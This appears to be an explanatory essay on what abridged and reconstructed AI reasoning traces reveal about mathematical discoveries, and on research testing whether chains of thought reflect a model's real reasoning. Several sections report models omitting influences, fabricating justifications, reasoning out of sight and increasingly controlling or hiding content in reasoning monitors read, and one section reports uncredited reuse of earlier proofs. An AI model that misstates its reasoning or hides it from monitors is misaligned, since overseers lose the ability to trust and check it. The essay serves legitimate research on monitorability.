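- The training data. This includes both the problems a model practises on and the text it has read. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related version of the Euler problem before OpenAI announced its own results. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.
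- The amount of reinforcement learning. The laboratories have disclosed the cost of some runs, but not the cost of the training that made those runs possible.
- The handling of context. OpenAI hasn't explained when its mathematical runs use compaction, or how many chains an hour of Pro thinking contains.
- The failures. OpenAI has given one total for problems attempted, about 4,000, but not the list of problems or the number of attempts at each.
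- The raw traces. Outsiders have only abridged traces, summaries and reconstructed accounts of these runs.

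## What published summaries of long runs show and what they leave out

Several of the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof also read OpenAI's abridged trace of the run and wrote about it. Their comments are the best available guide to what a published summary can show and how hard it is to draw conclusions from a text someone else has shortened.

### Which document has 125 pages?

In its announcement, OpenAI linked to three documents: the model's proof, the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, and the abridged trace. News reports sometimes confused them. Noqta's *OpenAI Reasoning Model Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Math Conjecture* (2026) credits the model with a 125-page proof. The companion paper has only about 20 pages, and the proof itself is unlikely to be that long, since Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, writes that it didn't take him long to convince himself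 that the argument was correct. Noqta also lists Gowers among the people who verified the proof, but he writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail.

The 125 pages may be the length of the abridged trace, though this is a guess. If it's right, and the raw trace had between 200 and 900 pages, OpenAI removed between 38% and 86% of the text.

### What the model had to find

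The trace is easier to follow if you know what the model was looking for. Understanding AI illustrates Erdős's grid with the number 65, which is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid spacing is 1/√65, a point one step across and eight up is exactly one unit away, and so is a point four across and seven up. Counting every direction, each point has 16 others at distance one, unless it is near the edge.

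65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours:

| Number | Neighbours at distance one | Neighbours as a power of the number |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 65 = 5 × 13 | 16 | 0.66 |
| 1,105 = 65 × 17 | 32 | 0.49 |
| 32,045 = 1,105 × 29 | 64 | 0.40 |
| 1,185,665 = 32,045 × 37 | 128 | 0.35 |

The grid needs at least about as many points as the number in the first column, or most of those neighbours will fall outside it. The last column therefore shows roughly how far the exponent in Erdős's count exceeds 1. This excess keeps falling because each new prime is larger than the last, so each doubling takes more extra points than the one before. For a counterexample, the excess has to stop falling.

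In the companion paper, Will Sawin explains why it doesn't look promising to replace the Gaussian integers behind Erdős's grid with the integers of another number field (a finite extension of the rational numbers), though the idea is a natural one. In any one fixed field, the main terms of the count are the same as Erdős's, so someone who tried one field after another would see no sign that the choice of field matters.

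The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and lets the field grow. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, a single prime, 101, splits into more and more factors as the degree rises. Each pair of factors does the job that a new prime did in the grid, but the prime itself never gets any larger. The construction then gives

$$2\nu \ge \left(\frac{u\pi R^2}{4v\delta^2}\right)^f, \qquad n \le \left(\frac{9R^2}{\delta^2}\right)^f,$$

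where ν is the number of pairs at distance one, n is the number of points and f is half the degree of the field. R is the size of the region that the points come from, and δ is a lower limit on their spacing. The number u reflects how many elements of length one the field supplies, and v measures how skewed its lattice of integers is. If u > 36v/π, the left-hand bracket is larger than the right-hand one. Raising both to the power f then leaves the exponent above 1 by at least a fixed amount, however many points there are.

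In most sequences of growing fields, v would also grow and cancel the gain. But number theorists have known since the 1960s how to build infinite towers of fields in which v stays bounded. The simplified proof gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but a separate refinement by Sawin raises it to 1.014.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. So the most interesting thing the trace could show is how the model got from one field to a sequence of fields of increasing degree.

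### The course of the trace

In his part of the companion paper, Arul Shankar describes a trace in which the model went fairly quickly through a vast array of ideas from many areas of mathematics. It reached the crucial idea in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", and then worked quite methodically towards the proof.

Alon and colleagues also quote a passage about algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The condition that two points are one unit apart is a polynomial equation, so the model could assume that the best arrangements have algebraic coordinates, though the polynomials might have enormous degree. The passage raises the possibility that this is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples" and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Noga Alon had made a similar connection between discrete geometry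 and number theory.

This could be where the growing degree came from, since the model treats high degree as an opportunity, while Tsimerman had treated it as a reason to stop. But the printed quotation has gaps, and the companion paper doesn't give the number of pages between the quotation and the paragraph with the crucial idea. The model may have got from one to the other in two pages or spent fifty pages on fixed fields in between.

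Going by Sawin's analysis, those fifty pages would contain one attempt after another that only reproduced Erdős's count. If the model made such attempts, it ran into the obstacle and found a way around it. If it didn't, it may never have run into the obstacle, and it would have succeeded more by luck. Before he had seen the solution, Gowers found it easy to imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things until one worked, though he doesn't claim that this happened. The failed attempts would help to decide between these possibilities, but anyone shortening a trace is most likely to cut them.

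### Did the model lean towards a counterexample?

Shankar noticed that a large majority of the model's thoughts went into constructing a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture was true. He takes this as evidence of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions.

An abridged trace isn't very good evidence of how a model divided its effort. Suppose the model wrote 150 pages trying to prove a conjecture and 150 trying to disprove it, and found a counterexample. An editor might keep only 30 pages of the failed proof attempts but 90 pages of the search for a counterexample, because those lead up to the answer. Three quarters of the abridged text would then be about counterexamples, even though the model spent only half its pages on them.

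A reader who sees only a successful run will similarly tend to overestimate how often the model looks mainly for a counterexample. The conjecture is false, so a run that never stopped trying to prove it could not have succeeded. Suppose the model looks mainly for a counterexample in half its runs and solves the problem in 80% of those, and looks mainly for a proof in the other half and succeeds in 20% of those. Overall, it succeeds half the time, which is about the rate OpenAI measured at its largest budget, but in 80% of the successful runs it looked mainly for a counterexample.

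The prompt could also matter. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a counterexample. If the unit distance prompt favoured one answer, Shankar's observation would be weaker evidence of the model's own inclinations.

OpenAI could probably settle much of this without new runs. It had to run its models on the problem repeatedly to measure their success rate, so it should already have both failed and successful attempts to compare.

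### Choices and sources

The model's proof was valid but more complicated than it needed to be. Alon and colleagues changed three choices in the construction:

| Part of the construction | Model's proof | Simplified proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of fixed primes | A suitably large number | One |
| Powers of the prime factors | First power only | Higher powers |
| Growth of the tower of fields | Degree multiplied by 3 at each step | Degree multiplied by 2 at each step |

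The mathematicians looked in the summarized trace for an explanation of the model's choice of tower. They found one line about possible "nuisances" with steps of 2 that disappear with steps of 3. They are still unsure of the reason, because steps of 2 made the notation slightly simpler when they tried them. The raw trace may contain a calculation that led the model to avoid steps of 2, or it may contain nothing more on the subject than that remark.

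Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown how to build such towers with infinitely many primes that split completely. The model's proof includes a weaker version of their argument, and Victor Wang thinks the trace likely indicates that the model used their work.

Melanie Matchett Wood also notes that the model's paper doesn't properly reference several closely related ideas. She writes that if a person had left out those references, mathematicians would assume the person had found the ideas independently. That assumption doesn't work for a model, which is in some sense familiar with all the earlier literature. A mention of a paper in the model's trace is good evidence that the model knew the paper, but a trace that names no sources doesn't show that the ideas were new, because the model may have learned them in training.

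### Accounts that a model writes afterwards

For each of its ten results of August 2026, OpenAI instead released what it called "a model's narration of its thinking process." Willison explains that a model used unpublished reasoning traces to reconstruct how the proofs came together. The resulting document, *How the Ideas Came Together*, has 62 pages, or about six per result.

A chain of thought that OpenAI published when it launched o1 shows, on a small scale, what such an account can lose. The model has to find the cipher rule by which "oyfjdnisdr" stands for "Think". It tries every second letter, then the other five, and can't match either set to the word. Its next ideas are columns of letters and a more complex cipher. It then compares the ten letters with the five in "Think" and arrives at the possibility that each letter of the word corresponds to a pair.

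The word can be decoded by averaging the alphabet positions of each pair of letters. The letters o and y are 15th and 25th, and their average is 20, which is t. Someone who already knew the rule might write that the coded text is twice as long as the word, so each letter comes from a pair, and averaging the pair gives the letter. That account is accurate, but it leaves out the ideas that failed and makes the step to pairs and averages look almost automatic.

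Henry Yuen, who had spent years researching one of the ten problems, had trouble with the account of its solution. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reproduces his comments. The problem concerns a game in which two players who can't communicate answer questions from a referee, and which they can't win every time. The problem is to determine how quickly their chance of winning all of n such games, played at once, falls as n grows. In the quantum version, the players may share entangled particles.

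Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least as fast as some power of n. The model proved that it falls exponentially. For example, with 100 games, a bound of 1/n gives 1%, while a bound of $0.9^n$ gives about 0.003%.

Yuen called the account "interesting but opaque". After stating the problem, it introduces a particular purification (a description of a quantum state as part of a larger one) through a leap of intuition, then uses exotic calculations to show that the purification works. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still wouldn't know why anyone would have tried this approach.

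The model that wrote the account may have left out a long search for the right purification, or the leap may be just as abrupt in the raw trace. These possibilities suggest very different things about how the model does mathematics, and readers can't tell from the account which one happened.

The writing may be at fault. Yuen complained that the paper also spends a long time on routine set-up, then introduces its main new idea in the fourth section as if it were obvious. The mathematician Elliot Glazer agrees that Astra's greatest weakness in explaining proofs is failing to identify which parts are hard. A model with this weakness would also do poorly at selecting which parts of a long trace to include in a six-page account.

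People also have trouble judging a step's difficulty in hindsight, as two experts' different impressions of the same finished proof show. Wood believes that if the same experts had been asked to look for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, and had spent as long on it as they spent on the model's solution, they would have found one. Tsimerman finds the construction intimidating even for someone who knows how it goes, and warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

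A reconstructed account is also unreliable about where ideas came from. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that OpenAI's result on packing spheres depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Another result concerned groups that simpler groups can't approximate in a certain way, and its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Miller says the failure to credit earlier work is systematic and points to research misconduct. OpenAI corrected its announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper.

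Suppose the model had learned Miller's argument in training and used it without naming the source. Another model could read the whole trace, describe it accurately, and still present the argument as the first model's own idea. To avoid this, the second model would have to recognise the argument from its own knowledge of the literature.

Sometimes it isn't clear which proof an account should explain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied the Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Anyone reconstructing the discovery would have to find out where each proof came from.

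### Ten summaries for 372 families of results

According to Free Press Journal, the ten reasoning summaries in OpenAI's October release are abridged and cover subjects including number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and equations related to fluids.

The release contained much less than OpenAI's advisers had wanted. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians, which includes Wood, had proposed that companies publish both their agents' reasoning and the prompts. The group later described the release as the beginning of a process of human understanding rather than its completion.

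Ten summaries would be a small sample even if OpenAI had picked them at random. If a fifth of the successful runs depended on a lucky guess at the decisive step, there would be an 11% chance that a random sample of ten included none of those runs. A company may also prefer to summarise the runs that are easiest to follow or have the most interesting ideas, which would make its model's reasoning look more orderly than it usually is.

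All ten accounts also come from runs that produced a result. Wood wrote that the unit distance proof doesn't show all the times AI has claimed to have a proof and been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed in August, as thezvi notes, that the company had tried other major problems without success, but the accounts describe only the solved ones.

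Suppose that in nine out of ten summaries of successful runs, the model tests small cases before attempting a general argument. To judge whether this habit helps it solve hard problems, readers would also need to know how often it appears in failed runs. If it appears in nine out of ten of those too, it doesn't explain why some runs succeed.

Epoch AI had a better basis for such comparisons when it surveyed mathematicians about 29 reasoning traces that OpenAI had shared. The traces came from o3-mini-high, an earlier reasoning model, working on a set of difficult math problems called FrontierMath. Thirteen of them ended in a correct answer. The mathematicians all agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. The sixteen failures show that this knowledge wasn't always enough to solve the problems, which the mathematicians might have missed if they had read only the successes.

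OpenAI also published its failed attempts at First Proof. These were proofs rather than reasoning traces, so they show where an argument went wrong but not how the model arrived at the error.

### Why developers withhold raw traces

OpenAI cited monitoring, user experience and competition as its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. These reasons justify hiding the chain in everyday products better than they justify withholding the trace of a famous proof.

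The argument about monitoring is that training a model to write presentable reasoning can hide bad behaviour. If the training system lowers the reward whenever the model writes about cheating on a test, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The developer may then lose its best warning sign without fixing the behaviour.

But publishing a trace after a run has ended doesn't affect the reward. It could still create indirect pressure, for example if embarrassing passages led the company to train later models to write more carefully. The company could avoid that by keeping complaints about published traces out of its training. So the monitoring argument applies mainly to training on the chain of thought, and is only a weak reason not to publish it.

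Copying by competitors is a more serious concern. Gandhi and colleagues' model learned to check and backtrack even from wrong example solutions, so a competitor could learn something useful from raw traces of failed runs as well as successful ones. A summary leaves out most of the checking and backtracking, so competitors can learn less from it, but researchers also learn less about how the model works.

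The more text a developer releases, the more a competitor could gain by training on it. A single trace of 200,000 tokens contains as much text as about 33 of DeepSeek's mathematical training examples, which isn't much to train a model on. If the 372 results of October took 540,000 tokens each, their traces would total about 200 million tokens, as much as 33,000 of DeepSeek's examples. The risk of copying is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold the October traces than the unit distance trace. But even one raw trace could reveal something about OpenAI's methods, such as whether the model summarised its earlier work during the run.

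The concern for users hardly applies to mathematicians who have asked to see the reasoning. It makes more sense in products, where most customers want an answer and not thirty pages of false starts. But Anthropic has a different model write the product summaries, so a mistake in a summary may come from that model rather than from the original reasoning. A customer trying to find out why an answer was wrong can't tell which, and the summary may leave out the faulty step altogether.

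### What raw traces from open models make possible

With an open-weight reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, anyone can read the whole chain of thought. Researchers can keep the failed attempts, measure how long each one was and count how often the model tried a particular approach. They have also released collections of hundreds of thousands of complete traces. Researchers can't use these to learn how OpenAI's unreleased models reason, but they can use them to test how much a summary distorts the original reasoning.

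Researchers could test what a summary leaves out by having a second model summarize a raw trace with 40 abandoned approaches, then counting how many of the 40 remain. They could also ask people who had read only the summary which approach took up the most pages and what led the model to the decisive step, then check their answers against the full trace.

A variation could measure the effect of hindsight separately. Researchers could give one model the whole trace, including the solution, and another only the pages before the decisive step, then have both summarise those earlier pages at the same length. If the model given the solution devoted much more space to the ideas that turned out to matter, researchers could attribute the difference to hindsight rather than to shortening alone. The results would depend on the summarising model and its instructions, so they would give only a rough idea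 of how OpenAI's own editing changed the unit distance trace.

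## Experiments on whether a full trace shows the reasoning

Even if OpenAI released the whole raw trace of the unit distance run, it might not contain all of the model's reasoning. Gowers raises this doubt in the paper by Alon and colleagues, where he considers whether AI searches for ideas much less efficiently than people do. He saw no obvious sign of that in the chain of thought, but added that a lot of "actual thought" might be going on behind each step the model wrote.

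This could make a large difference on his measure of difficulty. Suppose the model compares eight approaches inside its layers and writes down only the most promising one. Picking one approach out of eight is worth three bits of hint, so the text would understate the search by a factor of eight. If the text showed thirty failed approaches, the model could have searched through 240.

### What can happen behind one written step

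Researchers can sometimes examine the computation behind a step directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the internal signals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of signals represented the rough size of the sum, and another represented its last digit, 5, based on the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

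That explanation came after the answer, so it isn't quite a chain of thought. But the same study found a similar problem in written working. The researchers gave the model a calculation that ended with multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that they had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. Its internal signals showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to get this value, although the text looked like an ordinary calculation running forwards.

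These are single steps in a small model. Nobody has traced the internal signals behind a 300-page argument, so most of the evidence on long traces comes from cruder experiments, in which researchers change what the model reads or writes and check whether its answer changes.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

One way to test a trace is to add something to the prompt that could bias the model's answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), and the models chose (A) more often. In another test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

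Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

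Some answers would have changed even without the hint, and the researchers corrected for this. Suppose a question has four options, and the model switches to the hinted option 30% of the time and to each of the other two options 3% of the time. Chance accounts for about 3 of the 30 percentage points, so the hint caused about 90% of the switches to the hinted option. If the chain mentions the hint in 22.5% of those switches, the corrected rate is 22.5 ÷ 0.9 = 25%.

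According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The models weren't leaving the hint out to save space, since Chen and colleagues also found that chains that omitted it were longer on average. Claude's averaged about 2,060 tokens, compared with 1,440 for the chains that mentioned it.

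More reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers initially made Claude mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Exame reports that the models often made up a justification for the wrong answer instead of writing that they had followed the hint.

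In 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised a good objection to reading the 25% as a measure of overall honesty. They argued that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. A model that has seen the professor's answer might search harder for arguments in its favour and then choose it because of them. Its chain would then include the arguments that led to the answer, but not the hint that prompted the search. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

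For a mathematical run, the nearest thing to a hint is a half-remembered paper. If a model mentioned such sources as rarely as Claude mentioned hints, a trace that named no source would tell us very little. Suppose there is a 50% chance beforehand that the model drew on a particular paper. If it names the paper a quarter of the time when it has used it, and never otherwise, then finding no mention lowers the chance only to

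$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 43\%.$$

The true rate for papers could be very different, since nobody has measured it on long proofs.

Planted hints are also somewhat artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions that arise without them. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then reversed the question. Some models answered yes both times, with plausible reasons for each answer. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of systematic inconsistency on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on did so on only 0.04%. The researchers also found solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in which a model made an unjustified leap and presented it as rigorous. Such leaps matter more for long reasoning runs because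 they can occur in any long proof, though they are visible in the text, where a careful reader or a proof checker can find them.

### Reasoning that the model has to write

The hints in these experiments were so easy to use that a model could read "the answer is C" and choose C without writing anything about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that this is why so many hints went unmentioned. They distinguish a chain of thought that justifies an answer the model already has from one that computes the answer. In the second case, the text has to contain the working because the model needs it to reach the answer.

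In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR repeated Anthropic's experiment with harder hints, so that the models had to do a calculation to get the answer from the hint. They nearly always wrote the calculation out. The paper also describes an experiment in which two Gemini models could not disguise their reasoning on hard science questions without becoming significantly less accurate.

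This is reassuring about runs of hundreds of pages, because they deal with problems very different from questions a model can answer at once. A disproof of Erdős's conjecture needs bounds, definitions and intermediate results that depend on one another. The theorems about serial computation suggest that a model must write many of these down. If a lemma on page 290 uses a number the model calculated much earlier, that number is probably in the text.

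But the argument applies better to the working than to the ideas. Deciding to look at number fields takes one sentence, and a model may be able to make that decision in a single pass through its layers, using associations it learned in training. The trace would then contain the decision and what followed from it, but not what led to it. The most interesting question about the unit distance run is how the model arrived at fields of growing degree, and that is a short, consequential step that a model doesn't have to work out in writing.

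Whether a calculation has to be written out also depends on the model. A stronger model may need no writing for a calculation that takes a weaker one a page, so its trace can have larger gaps. The experiments used chains of a few pages at most, with influences the researchers had chosen. Their results support a general expectation about long mathematical traces, but none of the experiments tested it on such a trace.

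### Cutting, altering and resampling steps

A more direct test is to interfere with the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains short and asked for the answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same despite such changes, the model probably wasn't relying on the chain.

Removing the whole chain of reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers on three tests of general science and knowledge, but more than 60% on a set of algebra problems. Rewording the chain made little difference, which suggests that the models relied on the meaning of the steps rather than their exact wording.

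On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on what they had written. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), by contrast, reports that larger models rely more on their written steps, regardless of how developers trained them after pretraining. The choice of questions could explain some of the difference. A large model has little need for written steps on questions it can answer without them, so it will appear to rely on them less on an easy test than on a hard one.

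Long traces also make these experiments harder to interpret. If a lemma appears on pages 40, 90 and 150, deleting one statement of it may not change the answer, even though the proof depends on the lemma. A model can also correct an inserted mistake. In both cases, the experimenter sees the same answer and may wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the step.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by resampling. The researchers took a trace from an open model and had the model continue it 100 times from just before a particular sentence and 100 times from just after it. If the two sets of continuations led to different answers, the sentence mattered. The researchers concentrated on continuations that began with something different in meaning, because the model often just reworded the original sentence.

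One example in the study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the quick answer is 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The sentence that made the most difference was the one where the model decided to convert the number to decimal as another way of solving the problem. That sentence raised the chance of a correct answer before the model had done any of the conversion. Across the study, sentences where the model made a plan or doubted its earlier work tended to matter more than sentences where it carried out a calculation.

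*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on hints from the same group, found that an unmentioned hint influenced the chain gradually, making many steps slightly more favourable to the hinted answer. The influence lasted even after the researchers removed the hint and let the model continue from what it had already written. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's objection, because it means the hint affected the answer through the text.

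Resampling every sentence of a very long run would be extremely expensive. Take a trace of 200,000 tokens with 25 tokens to a sentence:

| Trace | Sentences | Average length of a continuation | Tokens for 100 continuations per sentence |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2,000 tokens (3 pages) | 80 | 1,000 | 8 million |
| 200,000 tokens (300 pages) | 8,000 | 100,000 | 80 billion |

The long trace is 100 times the length of the short one, but the experiment on it takes 10,000 times as many tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's current price of $20 per million tokens, the experiment costs $160 for the short trace and $1.6 million for the long one.

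Testing a single passage is much cheaper. Shankar identified a paragraph beginning "Suppose optimistically that" as the place where the crucial idea appears. If that paragraph comes halfway through the run, generating 100 continuations from before it and 100 from after it would take about 20 million tokens, or $400. If the model finds the proof in 50% of the continuations from before the paragraph and 95% of those from after it, the idea arose in that paragraph. If the rate is already 95% thirty pages earlier, the model was already on course to find the proof, and the paragraph only put the idea into words. With 100 continuations, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell these cases apart.

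Only OpenAI could run this experiment, because it needs the model as well as the trace.

### Meaningless and incorrect traces that still help

If a model gets better answers when it writes nonsense, the benefit of writing can't come entirely from the text's meaning. Lanham and colleagues found no improvement in answers when they replaced the chain of thought with dots, but a model might be able to learn to use the dots.

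Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a model can do reasoning that its trace doesn't show. They trained small transformers to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. On lists of 12 items, which have 220 possible triples, models that answered immediately were right about two thirds of the time, while models that first wrote a row of dots were right nearly every time. The dots hold no information, but the model does some computation at every position in the text, so more positions let it check more triples at the same time.

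Filler dots help only on problems that split into parts a model can do in parallel, because dots can't store a result for a later step to build on. The models learned to use the dots only when their training also included written solutions broken down in a suitable way. Pfau and colleagues therefore showed that the architecture allows hidden work behind filler words, not that ordinary models do it.

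More recent models seem to benefit from filler text without being taught to use it. In one test, GPT-6 Astra got about 77% of competition mathematics problems right without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, its accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, even though the numbers had nothing to do with the problems. On tests of other skills, adding numbers helped much less or lowered the score.

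If 500 irrelevant numbers can help a model, a page of restatements and false starts in a long run might help too. Some of the text in a 300-page trace could be useful to the model mainly as extra room for computation, and readers would be wrong to assume that those passages contribute to the argument.

Traces can also help when their content is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check the steps as well as the path. The trained models often wrote invalid steps and then a correct path.

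The researchers then paired each training maze with the steps from a different one. A model trained on these examples did about as well as one trained on the correct steps, and better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze, even though its steps weren't a record of a search.

The maze result does not carry over directly to research mathematics. The maze models learned to imitate supplied traces, whereas a reasoning model develops its own way of writing during reinforcement learning, as passages that help it reach correct answers become more common. A maze path is also short enough for a model to find without relying on the steps it writes. The final argument in a long proof must be correct line by line, which would be hard to manage if the working behind it were unrelated to the problem. The maze result is still a reason not to assume that a trace describes the process that produced the answer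 just because it looks like it does.

### What training does to the text

Rewards for correct answers do not train a model to make its reasoning readable to people. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. Guo and colleagues fixed this in DeepSeek-R1 by adding a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance.

Jose (2025) studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Many of them, though not the Claude models, produced chains with passages that neither people nor other AI models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. The chains were harder to follow on harder questions, so a run on an open research problem may be especially difficult to read.

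It isn't clear whether the unreadable text helps the model answer. When Jose made one model answer using only the readable parts of its chains, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped. But among repeated attempts at the same question, the less readable ones weren't more accurate. The text might be a private shorthand, extra room for computation, or a harmless habit that training never removed.

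The passages that Alon and colleagues quote from the unit distance run are in clear English, but OpenAI may have rewritten them, so we can't judge from them how readable the raw trace is.

Developers also train models to write less. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested in two ways whether this makes the chain a worse guide to the model's reasoning. To measure faithfulness, the researchers tested how well the chain helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. They also planted biasing factors, as in the hint experiments, and checked whether the chain revealed them. Shorter chains were often less useful for prediction, although some training methods cut the length by 40–65% without reducing their usefulness. The models acknowledged the biasing factors about as often as before. Where their chains did become less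 revealing, the drop depended on how much training had shortened them, not on their final length.

A trace is also easier to trust if the model has little control over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measures this control by giving models instructions for their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and less often when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, reinforcement learning cut the rate more than tenfold.

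Those figures are out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this kind of control, so the decrease in the small open model doesn't seem to be general.

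A chain of 1,000 tokens is only a page and a half. If a model complied in 99% of such stretches and its lapses were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 of them, or 300 pages, without a lapse. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning but find it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Models may therefore have the least control over their longest traces. The tests only cover models that were told to shape their reasoning, and there are no figures on how often models do this without being asked.

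### What models now do without writing

Gowers's suspicion becomes more plausible as models get better at solving problems within their layers, without writing any working. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at 40 minutes this way. None of the earlier models AISI tested got past about six minutes. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have an average of 90 minutes per problem.

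A different set of tests puts Astra's limit between eight minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the tests, and there were too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. The limit for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling when it announced the unit distance result, was about three minutes.

Astra's ability is very uneven. Its score on the competition problems was almost double GPT-5.5's 39%, but on sudoku it scored only 31%, compared with GPT-5.5's 25%. Solving a sudoku usually takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so a model would be expected to need to write them down. Long proofs are similar, so Astra's progress on competition problems doesn't mean it could do research mathematics without writing out its reasoning.

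Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Astra also seems to write out less of its reasoning in ordinary use. AISI found similar changes more widely. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people track what a model is doing are weakening, some faster than expected.

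Much of the improvement appears to come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI finds that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

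A plausible reason for the link is that textbooks and papers skip steps. To predict the number that follows "it is easy to see that x =", a model has to do the missing algebra before it writes the next token. As a model gets better at predicting such passages, it also gets better at doing mathematics without writing it down.

Pachocki gives better pretraining as one of three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. He also points out that leaving the chain of thought unsupervised lets OpenAI observe the ability a model gains from written reasoning, but could never reveal what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

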